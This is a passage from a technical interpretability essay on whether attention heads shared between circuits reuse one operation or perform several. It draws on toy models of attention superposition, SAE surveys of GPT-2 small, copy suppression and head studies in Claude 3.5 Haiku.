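| Loss from removing the whole head | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Loss from removing $e_1$ only | 3, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Cosine between the two outputs | 0 | 1 |

An overlap count relies on the first two rows, where the heads are identical. In a real network the formula for $s$ is only approximate, because later layers respond nonlinearly. But even an exact patching score would be one number per task and would leave out the direction.

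The last two rows don't settle the matter either, because a copying head can produce the same numbers. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for "Matthew" and "blue", and $e_1$ and $e_2$ raise the scores of those two words, the same matrix describes a head that copies whatever it attends to. Copying is a single operation because there is a regular relation between what the head reads and what it writes. That relation should also hold for words that nobody has tried yet, and the cosine between two outputs doesn't measure it.

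*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting attention heads, raises a similar problem with methods, such as sparse autoencoders, that break attention output into single directions. These methods split copying into many features, although it might be better understood as one behaviour. A researcher who counts the features could then mistake one job for several.

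### When both triggers are present

So far each prompt has contained only one trigger. Suppose a prompt has ten positions, including one token with $a$ and one with $b$, and the head could attend to either from the final position. Let each trigger have an attention score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. With only $a$ in the prompt, its share of attention is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+9}\approx 0.94$$

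With both triggers, each gets

$$\frac{e^5}{2e^5+8}\approx 0.49$$

The head now writes about $(1.5, 1.0)$, whereas with one trigger it would write $(2.8, 0)$ or $(0, 1.9)$. Each operation is about half as strong. If the score for $b$ rises from 5 to 8, $b$ gets 95% of the attention and $a$ gets 5%, so the operation for task A nearly disappears.

This competition happens separately at each position the head attends from. If one operation runs at the second "Robert" and the other at the final "to", the head can perform both at full strength in the same sentence.

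Adding the trigger for task B to a prompt for task A is therefore a useful way to test whether the triggers compete. A drop in the head's contribution to A shows that they do, but the operations may still be related, because a copying head that finds two suitable names also divides its attention.

Luger and colleagues point out that a head can implement the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving trigger A a much higher score than trigger B. On separate prompts, this one rule would look like two unrelated jobs. They don't know how often models use such rules, because they have studied only one pair of positions at a time, which can't show competition between positions.

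They would also like someone to split a head with several behaviours into separate heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together these reproduce the original output. This is harder because triggers compete for attention within a single head. In the equal-score example, the original head gives each trigger 49% of its attention when both are present, whereas two separate heads would each give their own trigger 94%. The split would match the original on prompts with one trigger but fail on prompts with both, so a fair test would need text in which the triggers occur together.

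### Polysemantic without superposition

If tasks A and B are unrelated, the two-direction head is polysemantic, but its output has no superposition because it has two dimensions for two operations.

Luger and colleagues use this possibility to distinguish heads from neurons. A neuron in an MLP block produces one number and adds that multiple of a fixed direction to the residual stream. If it fires on both poetry and dice, later components receive the same direction and can distinguish the two only by using the outputs of other neurons. Luger and colleagues count that as superposition by definition. A head's output can have as many dimensions as its internal space, so later components can distinguish its operations without using the outputs of other heads.

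Their claim about neurons is slightly too strong. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, describes a one-layer model trained to keep few neurons active, whose predictions depended only on the MLP block's output. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and no other neuron was active to separate the two cases. The model still predicted tokens such as "was" after a pronoun and "acy" after the "m", because the final softmax can favour different tokens at different activation strengths. A neuron can therefore distinguish two meanings by strength alone. But the model was trained under heavy artificial constraints that badly hurt its performance, and a head with dozens of output dimensions has much less need to rely on strength.

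*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests that training may stop at a solution that works well without being the best one. This could explain why unrelated operations would stay in one head even when there is room to separate them. If two features rarely occur together, mixing them rarely causes an error, so there is little pressure to separate them. The same should be true of operations that compete for attention only when both triggers are present.

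The post does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and it attributes a substantial share of observed polysemanticity to superposition. Luger and colleagues found a clearly polysemantic head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computes line widths and also does two unrelated jobs, but they have not determined whether superposition is involved.

A researcher can in principle remove the directions in a shared head that serve one task and leave the other task intact, unless the head uses superposition. In that case the directions overlap, and removing one operation also damages the others.

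### More operations than dimensions

The number of dimensions in a head also limits how many attention rules it can keep apart. The QK circuit scores a query vector $r$ against a key vector $s$ with the matrix $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, splits this score into separate terms:

$$r^\top \Omega\, s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(r\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot s)$$

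Each term adds to the score, weighted by the singular value $\sigma_k$, when the query contains direction $u_k$ and the key contains direction $v_k$. The $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_k$. The number of terms is at most the head's dimension.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, built a toy model in which they could compare an attention head's singular vectors with the true features. The model learns to compress a set of features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them, while the head learns to attend when the query contains a particular feature and the key contains its partner. Each pair has its own target score, so some pairs matter more than others.

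With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 such pairs, each pair got its own term, and the more important pairs had larger singular values. Franco and colleagues proved that if only one pair matters, the best $\Omega$ has a single term. That term's vectors point exactly along the two features when the full set of features is spread evenly in all directions.

They then gave the head five dimensions and raised the number of pairs from five to ten. The most important pairs each kept their own term, and all the remaining pairs shared the weakest term rather than interfering a little with all the others. The same happened with ten dimensions and up to twenty pairs.

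Sharing a term makes the head confuse the pairs. If the pairs $(x_5, y_5)$ and $(x_6, y_6)$ share one equally, it is proportional to

$$(x_5+x_6)(y_5+y_6)^\top = x_5y_5^\top + x_6y_6^\top + x_5y_6^\top + x_6y_5^\top$$

The last two products make the head attend when the query has a feature from one pair and the key has a feature from the other, which helps neither operation.

This undermines the direction test as well as the overlap count. If two unrelated tasks depend on pairs that share a term, the head reads the same direction in both, and removing that direction harms both. By these measurements, the head appears to perform one shared operation, but the overlap is only a result of its limited capacity.

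Franco and colleagues call the result preliminary. They studied a single head, and their target scores declined steadily, so there was always a least important pair to drop. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had suggested a different way around the limit. If a head represents each feature as a combination of a few singular vectors, it can respond to more concepts than it has dimensions. Ten vectors, for example, form 45 pairs. The toy model didn't learn that arrangement, but it might if all the operations were equally important.

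Theoretical work on shared representations also finds limits. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) studies what happens when one representation must support several tasks, each of which a single head and a linear classifier could easily handle alone. One of its results is a lower bound on the number of heads multiplied by the degree of the polynomial that processes their output, so a model with fewer heads needs a higher-degree polynomial.

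### One operation spread over several heads

A model might also spread one operation over several heads, none of which performs it alone. Researchers call this attention superposition. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan described an early toy example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than they would by chance. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if token 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4".

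If we add a second rule, "if token 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5", a single head cannot implement both rules by attending back to the 0. In the formula for a head's output, $h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}W_OW_Vx_j$, the current token affects only the attention shares $A_{ij}$. The 0 therefore always contributes the same vector, $W_OW_Vx_0$, scaled by its attention share. If this contribution raises the score of 4 after a 1, it will also raise the score of 4 after a 2.

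When the data contained more of these conflicting rules than the model had heads, it encoded each rule across at least two heads. The three researchers took this as a reason to be cautious about studying any head in isolation.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave a simpler explanation. Two heads turn out to be enough for a large number of these rules, with zero loss. Write $f(b)$ for the scores that favour the right prediction when the current token is $b$. The heads can then work as follows:

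- Head 0 always attends to the current token and writes $f(b)$, as though token 0 had appeared.
- Head 1 attends to token 0 if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes $-f(b)$.

The sum is $f(b)$ when token 0 is present and zero when it is absent. The heads implement one conditional and don't have to fit many rules into too little space. The July note therefore expresses new uncertainty about whether "attention head superposition" is the best description. Trained models are less tidy, and each head handles a subset of the rules.

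Even the tidy version would complicate circuit tracing. The table follows from the algorithm and gives the effect of each intervention on a prompt that contains token 0.

| Intervention on one head | Head 0 | Head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set its output to zero | prediction lost | no effect |
| Patch from a prompt without token 0 | no effect | prediction lost |
| Patch from a prompt with a different current token | prediction changes | no effect |

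The computation depends on both heads, but each intervention detects only one. Two researchers could trace the same task with different contrast prompts and report circuits with no heads in common.

### Five operations in two heads

Jermyn, Olah and Tom Conerly built another toy model for Anthropic's January 2024 notes, and it is a better candidate for genuine superposition. They generated five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and asked a model to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. The experiment had four steps:

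1. Fix five random, sparse OV circuits, $W_1$ to $W_5$.
2. For each sample, generate random residual vectors $X$ and five random, sparse attention patterns, $A_1$ to $A_5$.
3. Compute the target by applying all five features, adding up the results and setting negative values to zero.
4. Train a two-by-five mixing matrix that combines the five patterns into two and, with the same weights, the five OV circuits into two.

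Before negative values are set to zero, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_{f,g}(m_f\cdot m_g)\,A_f X W_g$$

where $m_f$ is the column of the mixing matrix for feature $f$, a vector with two entries. The terms with $f=g$ are the ones the model needs. The others apply one feature's OV circuit to what another feature attends to, and they vanish only if the two columns are perpendicular. At most two non-zero columns can be perpendicular in two dimensions, so the model must either drop some features or accept interference.

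The trained model arranged the columns in a geometry much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but only under certain conditions. When the OV circuits were dense, the researchers tended not to see superposition.

The formula suggests why. Even when only feature $f$ is active, its pattern also passes through the OV circuits of the other features, so sparse attention alone does not remove the interference. If the OV circuits are sparse too, the unwanted terms affect only a few entries of the output, and setting negative values to zero removes some of the remaining interference.

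The model in this experiment is given the attention patterns and only has to mix them, and it can use negative weights. A transformer head must produce its own pattern through a QK circuit and a softmax, which cannot give negative attention. The result makes superposition across OV circuits plausible, but it doesn't show that a trained head could produce the required patterns.

### Independent computations, shared heads

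Both of these toy models have more rules or features than heads. Heads can also be shared because the model's task constrains only the sum of their outputs.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on sequences generated by several hidden factors that evolve independently. To predict the next token, the model must keep a separate running estimate of each factor. The paper's theory specifies in advance how the model should update each estimate.

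*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that training places each of these factors in its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. Models with up to 480 dimensions still tended to use separate subspaces, even though they had plenty of dimensions available.

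*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that separate representations need not come with separate attention heads. Heads sometimes specialised in one factor, sometimes combined with other heads to update one factor, and sometimes contributed to several factors at once.

A small calculation shows how this can work. Suppose the relevance of past tokens fades at different rates for two factors, so that updating them requires different attention patterns, $T_1$ and $T_2$. The obvious solution gives each factor its own head. But two heads could also use the blended patterns

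$$P=\tfrac12T_1+\tfrac12T_2,\qquad Q=\tfrac34T_1+\tfrac14T_2$$

because the required patterns can be recovered exactly:

$$T_1=2Q-P,\qquad T_2=3P-2Q$$

Each factor has its own subspace, so a head's OV circuit can multiply the two factors by different numbers. The head with pattern $P$ multiplies the first factor by $-1$ and the second by 3, while the head with pattern $Q$ multiplies them by 2 and $-2$. The combined updates are exactly right, although neither head's attention pattern matches the pattern required for either factor. Both heads belong to both circuits, and removing either one makes both updates wrong.

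The study addresses this with a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines attention patterns with the OV circuits to calculate how much each position contributes to a given subspace across all heads. In the example, it would recover $T_1$ and $T_2$, which can't be seen in the individual heads.

The arrangement that appears depends on the generator's spectrum, the number of heads available, and the course of training. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the process that generates the data, and it determines how quickly the past loses relevance. It may matter because two factors that fade at the same rate need the same attention pattern, so one head can update both, while factors that fade at different rates need at least two patterns.

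This is probably the clearest counterexample to inferring a shared algorithm from shared heads, because the factors are independent by construction. But independent factors don't always require different operations. If two factors need the same attention pattern, a head that applies it to both is arguably performing one operation on two kinds of content, much as a copying head does with names and colours. It is more convincing to say that the head performs several operations when the factors need different patterns.

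### From toy models to language models

Toy models can show that a trained network can learn these arrangements, and sometimes which conditions produce them. They can't show how common the arrangements are in language models, because researchers choose the number of operations, their importance and how often they occur together. The two-direction head and the blended patterns establish even less, because they were constructed rather than learned in training.

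Attention superposition has been a research priority at Anthropic for some time, partly because of a toy model (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, *Progress on Attention*). Yet three years after the first skip-trigram experiment, Luger and colleagues report no confirmed case of one attentional feature spread over several heads in a real language model. They suspect such features exist but doubt that the existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture what happens in real heads. A convincing case would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together. A group of heads that each do an understandable part of a larger job would not count.

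The closest evidence comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which studies a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. Its method splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. It looks for a split in which only a few pieces are needed on any given input, and tests the result by removing the unneeded pieces in the combinations most likely to cause damage.

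In the attention layers, these pieces typically spanned several heads, and many of the pieces had recognisable roles, such as helping the model attend to the previous token. This suggests that the boundaries between heads don't always match those between operations, even in a model trained on real text. But a piece that spans several heads isn't necessarily in superposition. Each head might do a recognisable version of the same job, and then studying the heads one at a time would still work.

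## Watching a head across ordinary text

Toy models show what an attention head could compute. To find out what a trained head does, researchers run a language model on large amounts of ordinary text, without choosing a task first, and record where the head attends, what it writes and which predictions get worse without it. The several-operations reading of an overlap becomes more likely if the shared head has several unrelated functions, and the shared-operation reading becomes more likely if it has one very general function. Researchers have found heads of both kinds, and some that are hard to classify.

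### Several attention patterns in head 1.4

Head 1.4 of a small four-layer, attention-only model first drew researchers' interest as part of a circuit for Python docstrings. In the docstring prompts, it attended to recent tokens at some positions and acted as an induction head at others. Researchers then collected its attention on 5,000 prompts of web text and code from the model's training data, which gave about 5 million rows. Each row is the attention from one position to all the positions available to it. They labelled a row only if a single simple pattern accounted for at least 95% of it.

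The most common pattern was attention to the last few tokens. The next most common were inactive rows, where the head attended only to the markers at the start and end of the text, and rows that fitted no label. Many of the unlabelled rows also followed a regular pattern. For example, the head often attended from an indented line break to another line break with a deeper indent.

To see whether the patterns matter, the researchers wrote prompts that elicit three of them. At the position where each pattern occurs, they forced the head to attend only to the start marker.

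| Pattern | Prompts | Correct top prediction, normally | With the pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| Deeper indent | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Previous tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

The same change at other positions made little difference, so each pattern helps the model where it occurs. But attention patterns reflect only the QK half of a head. If the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to, the head could be applying the same mapping in all three patterns. The researchers made little progress on how the head produces the patterns, so it remains unclear how many operations it performs.

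### Succession and acronyms

*Successor Heads* sorted a head's behaviour by its effect on predictions instead. The head is 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and replaced the head's direct contribution to the final scores with its average. Wherever this made the prediction of the next token worse, they checked the text against four descriptions:

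- Succession: the correct token follows one of the five most attended tokens in a sequence, as "15" follows "14".
- Acronym: the correct token is an acronym whose last letter begins the most attended word, as in "Defense" and "OSD".
- Copying: the correct token is itself among the five most attended.
- Greater-than: the correct token comes later in a sequence than an attended token but is not its immediate successor, as with "first" and "third".

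Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss, and 28.7% fell outside all four categories. The other three categories made up the remaining third.

The four categories may not correspond to four separate operations. The head's OV circuit gives higher scores to items after the successor than to items before it, so attending to "first" also raises the score of "third" somewhat. The greater-than cases may therefore come from the same mapping as succession, in passages where the text skips a step. Acronyms don't fit that mapping, so they are better evidence for a second operation. After "the First Limited Corporation," the next token could be part of "Second" or "FLC", so researchers can't assume that a prompt triggers only one of the two behaviors.

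### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* is the source of an often useful but rather soft estimate, that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do more than one job. The researchers trained one SAE per layer on the outputs of all twelve heads, joined end to end. Each feature is then a direction $d_i$ made of twelve slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

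$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, they took the ten features with the largest share and read examples of text that activates them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, or 90%, had at least one feature that seemed to belong to something else. Eight of those 130 had only one or two such features.

The count depends on which features the reader regards as related. The ten features of head 8.1 each copy a different preposition, and the survey lists the head as a plausible single-purpose "preposition mover". The ten features of head 5.10 all respond to the topic of the text and raise the scores of words that suit it. The survey lists this head as multi-purpose because some of the topics are unrelated, although the researchers concede that "context head" might fairly describe a single job. The survey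 therefore treats copying "with" and copying "from" as one operation, but recognising two different topics as two. A reader who grouped features more broadly would have counted more than 14 single-purpose heads.

The researchers also checked one multi-purpose head, 10.2, without SAEs. Its top features suggested two tasks, copying a digit from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 hurt performance the most on both sets.

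This confirms that the head matters for both tasks, which is all that an overlap between two circuits can establish. Merullo and colleagues took a similar result as a sign of reuse because names and colours looked like similar problems, while here it is taken as evidence of two operations because digits and web addresses look like different ones. Both conclusions depend on a judgement about the tasks that doesn't come from the ablation. For 10.2 that judgement seems sound, since the random characters in a web address are usually not available to copy.

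The researchers treat unrelated features as proof that a head has several jobs, but this inference holds only if the features stand for different operations. A head's top ten features can also fail to reflect one of its jobs. For some heads in the IOI circuit, the top ten showed no sign of their IOI role, perhaps because that role is a small part of what they do.

### A negative mover with a general job

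Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative movers in the IOI circuit, lowers a name's score even when that name is the right answer. This makes little sense as a step in an algorithm for choosing names.

Head 10.7's behavior makes more sense on ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the head mostly corrects other components that copy too readily. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

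They tested this on a large collection of web text, looking at the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. In 80% of a sample of these cases, the earlier layers strongly predicted a word already in the text, the head attended mainly to that word, and the word was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

The head's weights support the same conclusion. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. When the query contains only the prediction of a token, that token's own key is the best match in the vocabulary in 95.7% of cases. These tests use idealised inputs, and McDougall and colleagues found that the head's real queries contain more than the predicted token.

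They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, kept only the part of the output that lowers an attended token's score, and replaced the rest with averages. Write $D_{\text{CS}}$ for how far this shifts the model's predictions (measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions) and $D_{\text{all}}$ for the shift when the head's whole direct contribution becomes an average. The share of the effect explained is

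$$1-\frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{all}}}=76.9\%$$

The restriction on attention is fairly loose, since it still lets the head attend to 50 tokens in a text of 1,000. The restriction on the output accounts for most of the loss, and on its own it preserves 81.1% of the effect. The 23% lost under both restrictions could come from a second operation or just from detail that the description leaves out.

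The most useful test for the question of reuse uses repeated random tokens, with no names. On these sequences, head 10.7 lowers the score of the token that an induction head would raise, and does so more than any other head in the model. It also ranks first for copy suppression on IOI. An operation that looked specific to choosing names therefore also appears on meaningless sequences, as the general description predicts.

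This description might also explain why a shared operation can be missing from an overlap count. GPT2-Medium's negative mover contributes very little to Colored Objects, perhaps because the model rarely predicts any colour strongly enough to activate the head. If so, the head would be capable of the same operation in both tasks but would perform it in only one. Nobody has tested this, and the theory is not yet precise enough to settle it, because McDougall and colleagues can't say exactly when copy suppression activates or how strongly.

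### Three jobs in the line-width head

With HeadVis, Luger and colleagues can browse a head's strongest attention across a large dataset and compare its internal vectors on those examples. One of the heads they examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku already had a job. It sits in an early layer and helps the model to work out how long the current line is, so that it can break the line at a regular width. On ordinary text it does three things:

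- From a line break, it attends to the previous line break. This is the behaviour that earlier work had studied.
- The model's tokeniser splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- The tokeniser also splits long words such as "interpretability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

Tokens that look different to a reader can still produce nearly the same vectors inside a head, so the three behaviours might be one. To check, Luger and colleagues took the pairs of tokens for which the head writes the most and collected its queries, keys and outputs. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each of the queries, keys and outputs. Few of the examples they looked at fell outside all three behaviours.

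Separate clusters do not quite prove separate operations, since a copying head's outputs for names and colours could form clusters too. Luger and colleagues use PCA only to suggest hypotheses, since the directions of greatest variance may have no effect on where the head attends.

Two other findings are evidence against treating the split years and the split words as a single behaviour, "attend to the earlier piece of a split word". When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years. The tokeniser splits all years up to 1999 in the same way, so a general rule for split words should apply to 1987 to 1999 as well. And when they looked for features that the head's weights treat like a year feature, they found only other features about years. There is strong evidence that the head does at least two unrelated jobs, and three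 seems likely.

The cut-off at 1986 was a surprise, because there was no sign of it in the attention patterns or the analysis of individual examples. A researcher can therefore see a behaviour in many examples without knowing the rule that governs it.

If one circuit contains this head because it breaks lines and another because it reads dates, the circuits merely happen to share a head and don't reuse an operation. This is about as clear a case of the several-operations reading as anyone has found in a production model, though nobody chose the two behaviours by comparing circuits. Luger and colleagues say they picked the head because its behaviours separated cleanly, so it doesn't show how common such heads are.

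### One template or many operations?

Attention patterns are harder to read in the middle layers, where a head often responds to what earlier components have written at a position rather than to the token itself. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for such cases that splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key.

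In a simple example, a head that completes rhymes attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The main pair of features is a query feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copies the attended token the same way an ordinary induction head does, but it matches sounds instead of tokens.

Luger and colleagues applied the method to a head that earlier work had studied on multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the query contains a feature indicating that the model is about to answer, the key contains a feature that marks an option as correct, and the head copies that option's label. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the name "answer selection" for any head that has this as at least one of its mechanisms, although the name suggests a specialised component.

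On ordinary text, none of the head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. They included a program that classifies the sentiment of a text and a dialogue between two speakers. PCA gave one continuous cloud with no clusters. In every example, the key contained a feature for content that the model had marked as relevant, the query contained a feature indicating that the model was about to produce matching content, and the output copied what the head attended to.

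The features were different each time. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. So the head might follow one rule or many separate rules that happen to have the same form.

The weights give some evidence on whether the head uses one rule or two. Let $q_1$ and $k_1$ be the multiple-choice query and key features, and $q_2$ and $k_2$ the sentiment ones. Let $s(q,k)=(W_Q\,q)\cdot(W_K\,k)$ be the attention score for a query and a key. If the rules are separate, $s(q_1,k_1)$ and $s(q_2,k_2)$ should be high, while the crossed scores $s(q_1,k_2)$ and $s(q_2,k_1)$ should be near zero. If there is one rule, all four should be high. The crossed pairs never occur in ordinary text, so it can't distinguish these cases, but we can still compute the crossed scores from the weights.

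Luger and colleagues looked at which features lie close to "correct answer" after $W_K$ has acted on them, and found other features that mark relevant content. These are nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them close to it. The same happens on the query side. If $W_K k_1\approx W_K k_2$, then $s(q_1,k_2)\approx s(q_1,k_1)$, so the two marks would be interchangeable to the head, which favours the explanation that it applies a single rule.

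This evidence isn't decisive. In the toy model from Franco and colleagues, a head with too few dimensions to keep unrelated rules apart also gave high scores to crossed pairs. The features that this head groups together do seem related in meaning, which a lack of dimensions alone would not explain. But "relevant content" is a broad label, and someone who has just seen a list of neighbouring features could probably fit it to a varied set. In a fairer test, people would decide which features mark relevant content before anyone computes where the weights put them.

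Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single job, but they say they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the job precise enough to check against every example in the dataset. They also don't know whether the head is in superposition with other heads.

Whether two tasks that share this head share an operation depends on how much the description of that operation has to predict. "Attend to whatever earlier components have marked, and copy it" rules out some behavior, such as writing the successor of what the head reads or lowering its score. But it does not explain how the model decides which option is correct or which sentiment label applies, because earlier components decide that and write the marks. The tasks could therefore share only the last step, much as IOI and Colored Objects share mover heads but use different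 heads to steer them.

### A rule that is hard to see in the text

In another middle-layer head of Claude 3.5 Haiku, controlled prompts revealed a rule that ordinary examples obscure. The head's strongest examples mostly involve places, but with no obvious pattern. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and saying that all of them are in one country, when one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

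The head's weights contain the rule too. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with a mean cosine of +0.17. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the mean falls to −0.47, while the mean for a country and cities in other countries is close to zero.

In ordinary text, the rule explained only some of the examples. In one puzzling case, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone who classified this head by the tokens it attends to would have dismissed the attention to "a" as noise.

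Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places. Their 185 sentences show that it can apply the rule, but not how much of its behaviour on ordinary text the rule explains.

### What a mixture of attention patterns does not prove

A much larger study seems to support the view that nearly every head has several jobs. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For every head and query, he divided the attention among twelve "operations", according to where the attended token is. These include the previous token, tokens 17 to 64 places back, an earlier copy of the current token, the start of a sentence, and content words at least 65 places back.

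About 60% of all attention went to "sinks", such as the start marker and line breaks, which heads seem to attend to when they have nothing to contribute. After Oskin excluded these, the largest of the twelve categories held just 23% of the median head's remaining attention. Only one head came close to having all its remaining attention in a single category. Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once.

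The categories don't fully support that conclusion, because most of them describe where a head attends. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small attends to an earlier copy of the word the model is about to predict, and that copy can be 5 tokens back or 500. The census would divide the head's attention among several distance bands and report a mixture, although most of the head's effect comes from one operation.

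The line-width head would have the opposite problem. Its attention from "776" to "1" and from "ability" to "interpret" would both count as attention to the previous token. The census would omit its attention between line breaks, because it treats line breaks as sinks. It would therefore classify the clearest example of a head with several jobs as an almost pure previous-token head.

A head can also attend strongly to a token and write almost nothing that later components use. Oskin did not ablate any heads, but he did test whether attention helps predict the model's output. Sixteen heads often attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. A simple rule that copies whatever followed that occurrence matched the model's prediction more often than comparable rules that ignore attention. In about four-fifths of the cases where these heads were right and the best text-matching rule was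 wrong, the passages had no preceding words in common. The heads were selecting earlier occurrences by content, which a count of attended positions can't show.

The twelve categories still show that very few heads in this model attend to a fixed position, at least in novels. This matters when deciding whether to call a head a "previous-token head" based on one task.

### From ordinary text to a particular task

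None of these surveys shows which of a head's behaviours a given circuit uses. A researcher who knows that the line-width head has three behaviours still can't tell from that which one matters for a new task, and it may not be the most common one. An unusual prompt can also trigger a behaviour too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary text.

A baseline from ordinary text can help connect the two. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) average a head's attention over a corpus for each pair of token types and use the averages to predict the head's usual output. They then measure how far its actual output departs from this prediction. The departure tends to be larger on prompts where the model relies more on information in the context, and the heads with the largest average departures include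 many that other researchers had already linked to learning from examples in a prompt.

For a shared head, a small departure in both tasks would suggest routine behaviour that the tokens alone explain. A large departure in both would show that context matters in each, but the two outputs could still point in unrelated directions.

Researchers can also take candidate behaviours from ordinary text and test them on the task itself. Wang and colleagues found that the early heads in IOI pass on a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, but they did not establish what form the signal takes. The SAEs for GPT-2 small, trained on general text, contained features for a repeated word that had earlier appeared before or after "and". Ablating these features on IOI prompts reduced the logit difference.

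The researchers then replaced the outputs of the two layers containing the induction heads with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had new names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. Wang and colleagues' templates always joined the two names with "and", so the original prompts could not separate the effect of position in the sentence from that of position relative to "and".

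## Comparing the directions a head reads and writes in each task

We can know what a shared head does on ordinary text without knowing whether two tasks use the same part of it. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions. If the tasks share one operation, we might expect them to share directions too, and researchers can test this by comparing the head's weights and outputs across tasks. This comparison is more informative than an overlap count, but we first need to correct the expectation to account for heads that copy.

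### One operation, different vectors

Suppose one head copies both "Matthew" and "blue", while a second head copies "Matthew" but turns "blue" into "sky". If the vectors for these words are all perpendicular, each head's output in the names task has a cosine of zero with its output in the colours task, even though only the first head performs the same operation in both tasks.

To tell the two heads apart, we have to compare what each one reads with what it writes. The first head raises the score of the attended word in both tasks, while the second does so only for names. Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their copying test, which passed name vectors through the OV circuit and checked whether the same name came out. Running the test on colour words would extend it to Colored Objects.

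The rule relating what a head reads to what it writes has to refer to something outside the head's own matrices, such as "the attended word's score rises" or "the score of the next item in the sequence rises". Fitting a linear map from the head's inputs to its outputs on names, then checking whether it predicts the outputs on colours, would not show that the head does the same job in both tasks. The OV circuit is a fixed linear map, so with enough varied data the fit would succeed for any head, including one with several unrelated jobs.

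Similar outputs can also be misleading, because a head might write nearly the same vector in both tasks when that vector encodes something as general as "an answer comes next".

### Splitting a head into singular directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD), which split the QK circuit into separate terms in the toy model from Franco and colleagues, also works on the OV circuit:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

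Each term reads one direction, $v_k$, and writes another, $u_k$. If $\bar x$ is the attention-weighted average of the vectors that the head attends to, its output is

$$h = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot\bar x)\,u_k$$

The directions stay the same on every prompt, and only the numbers $v_k\cdot\bar x$ change. A researcher can therefore list the terms each task needs and compare the two lists.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, did the first half of this for three tasks in GPT-2 small. Their procedure has four steps:

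1. Apply SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head, and to the matrices of the MLP blocks.
2. Give each term a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1.
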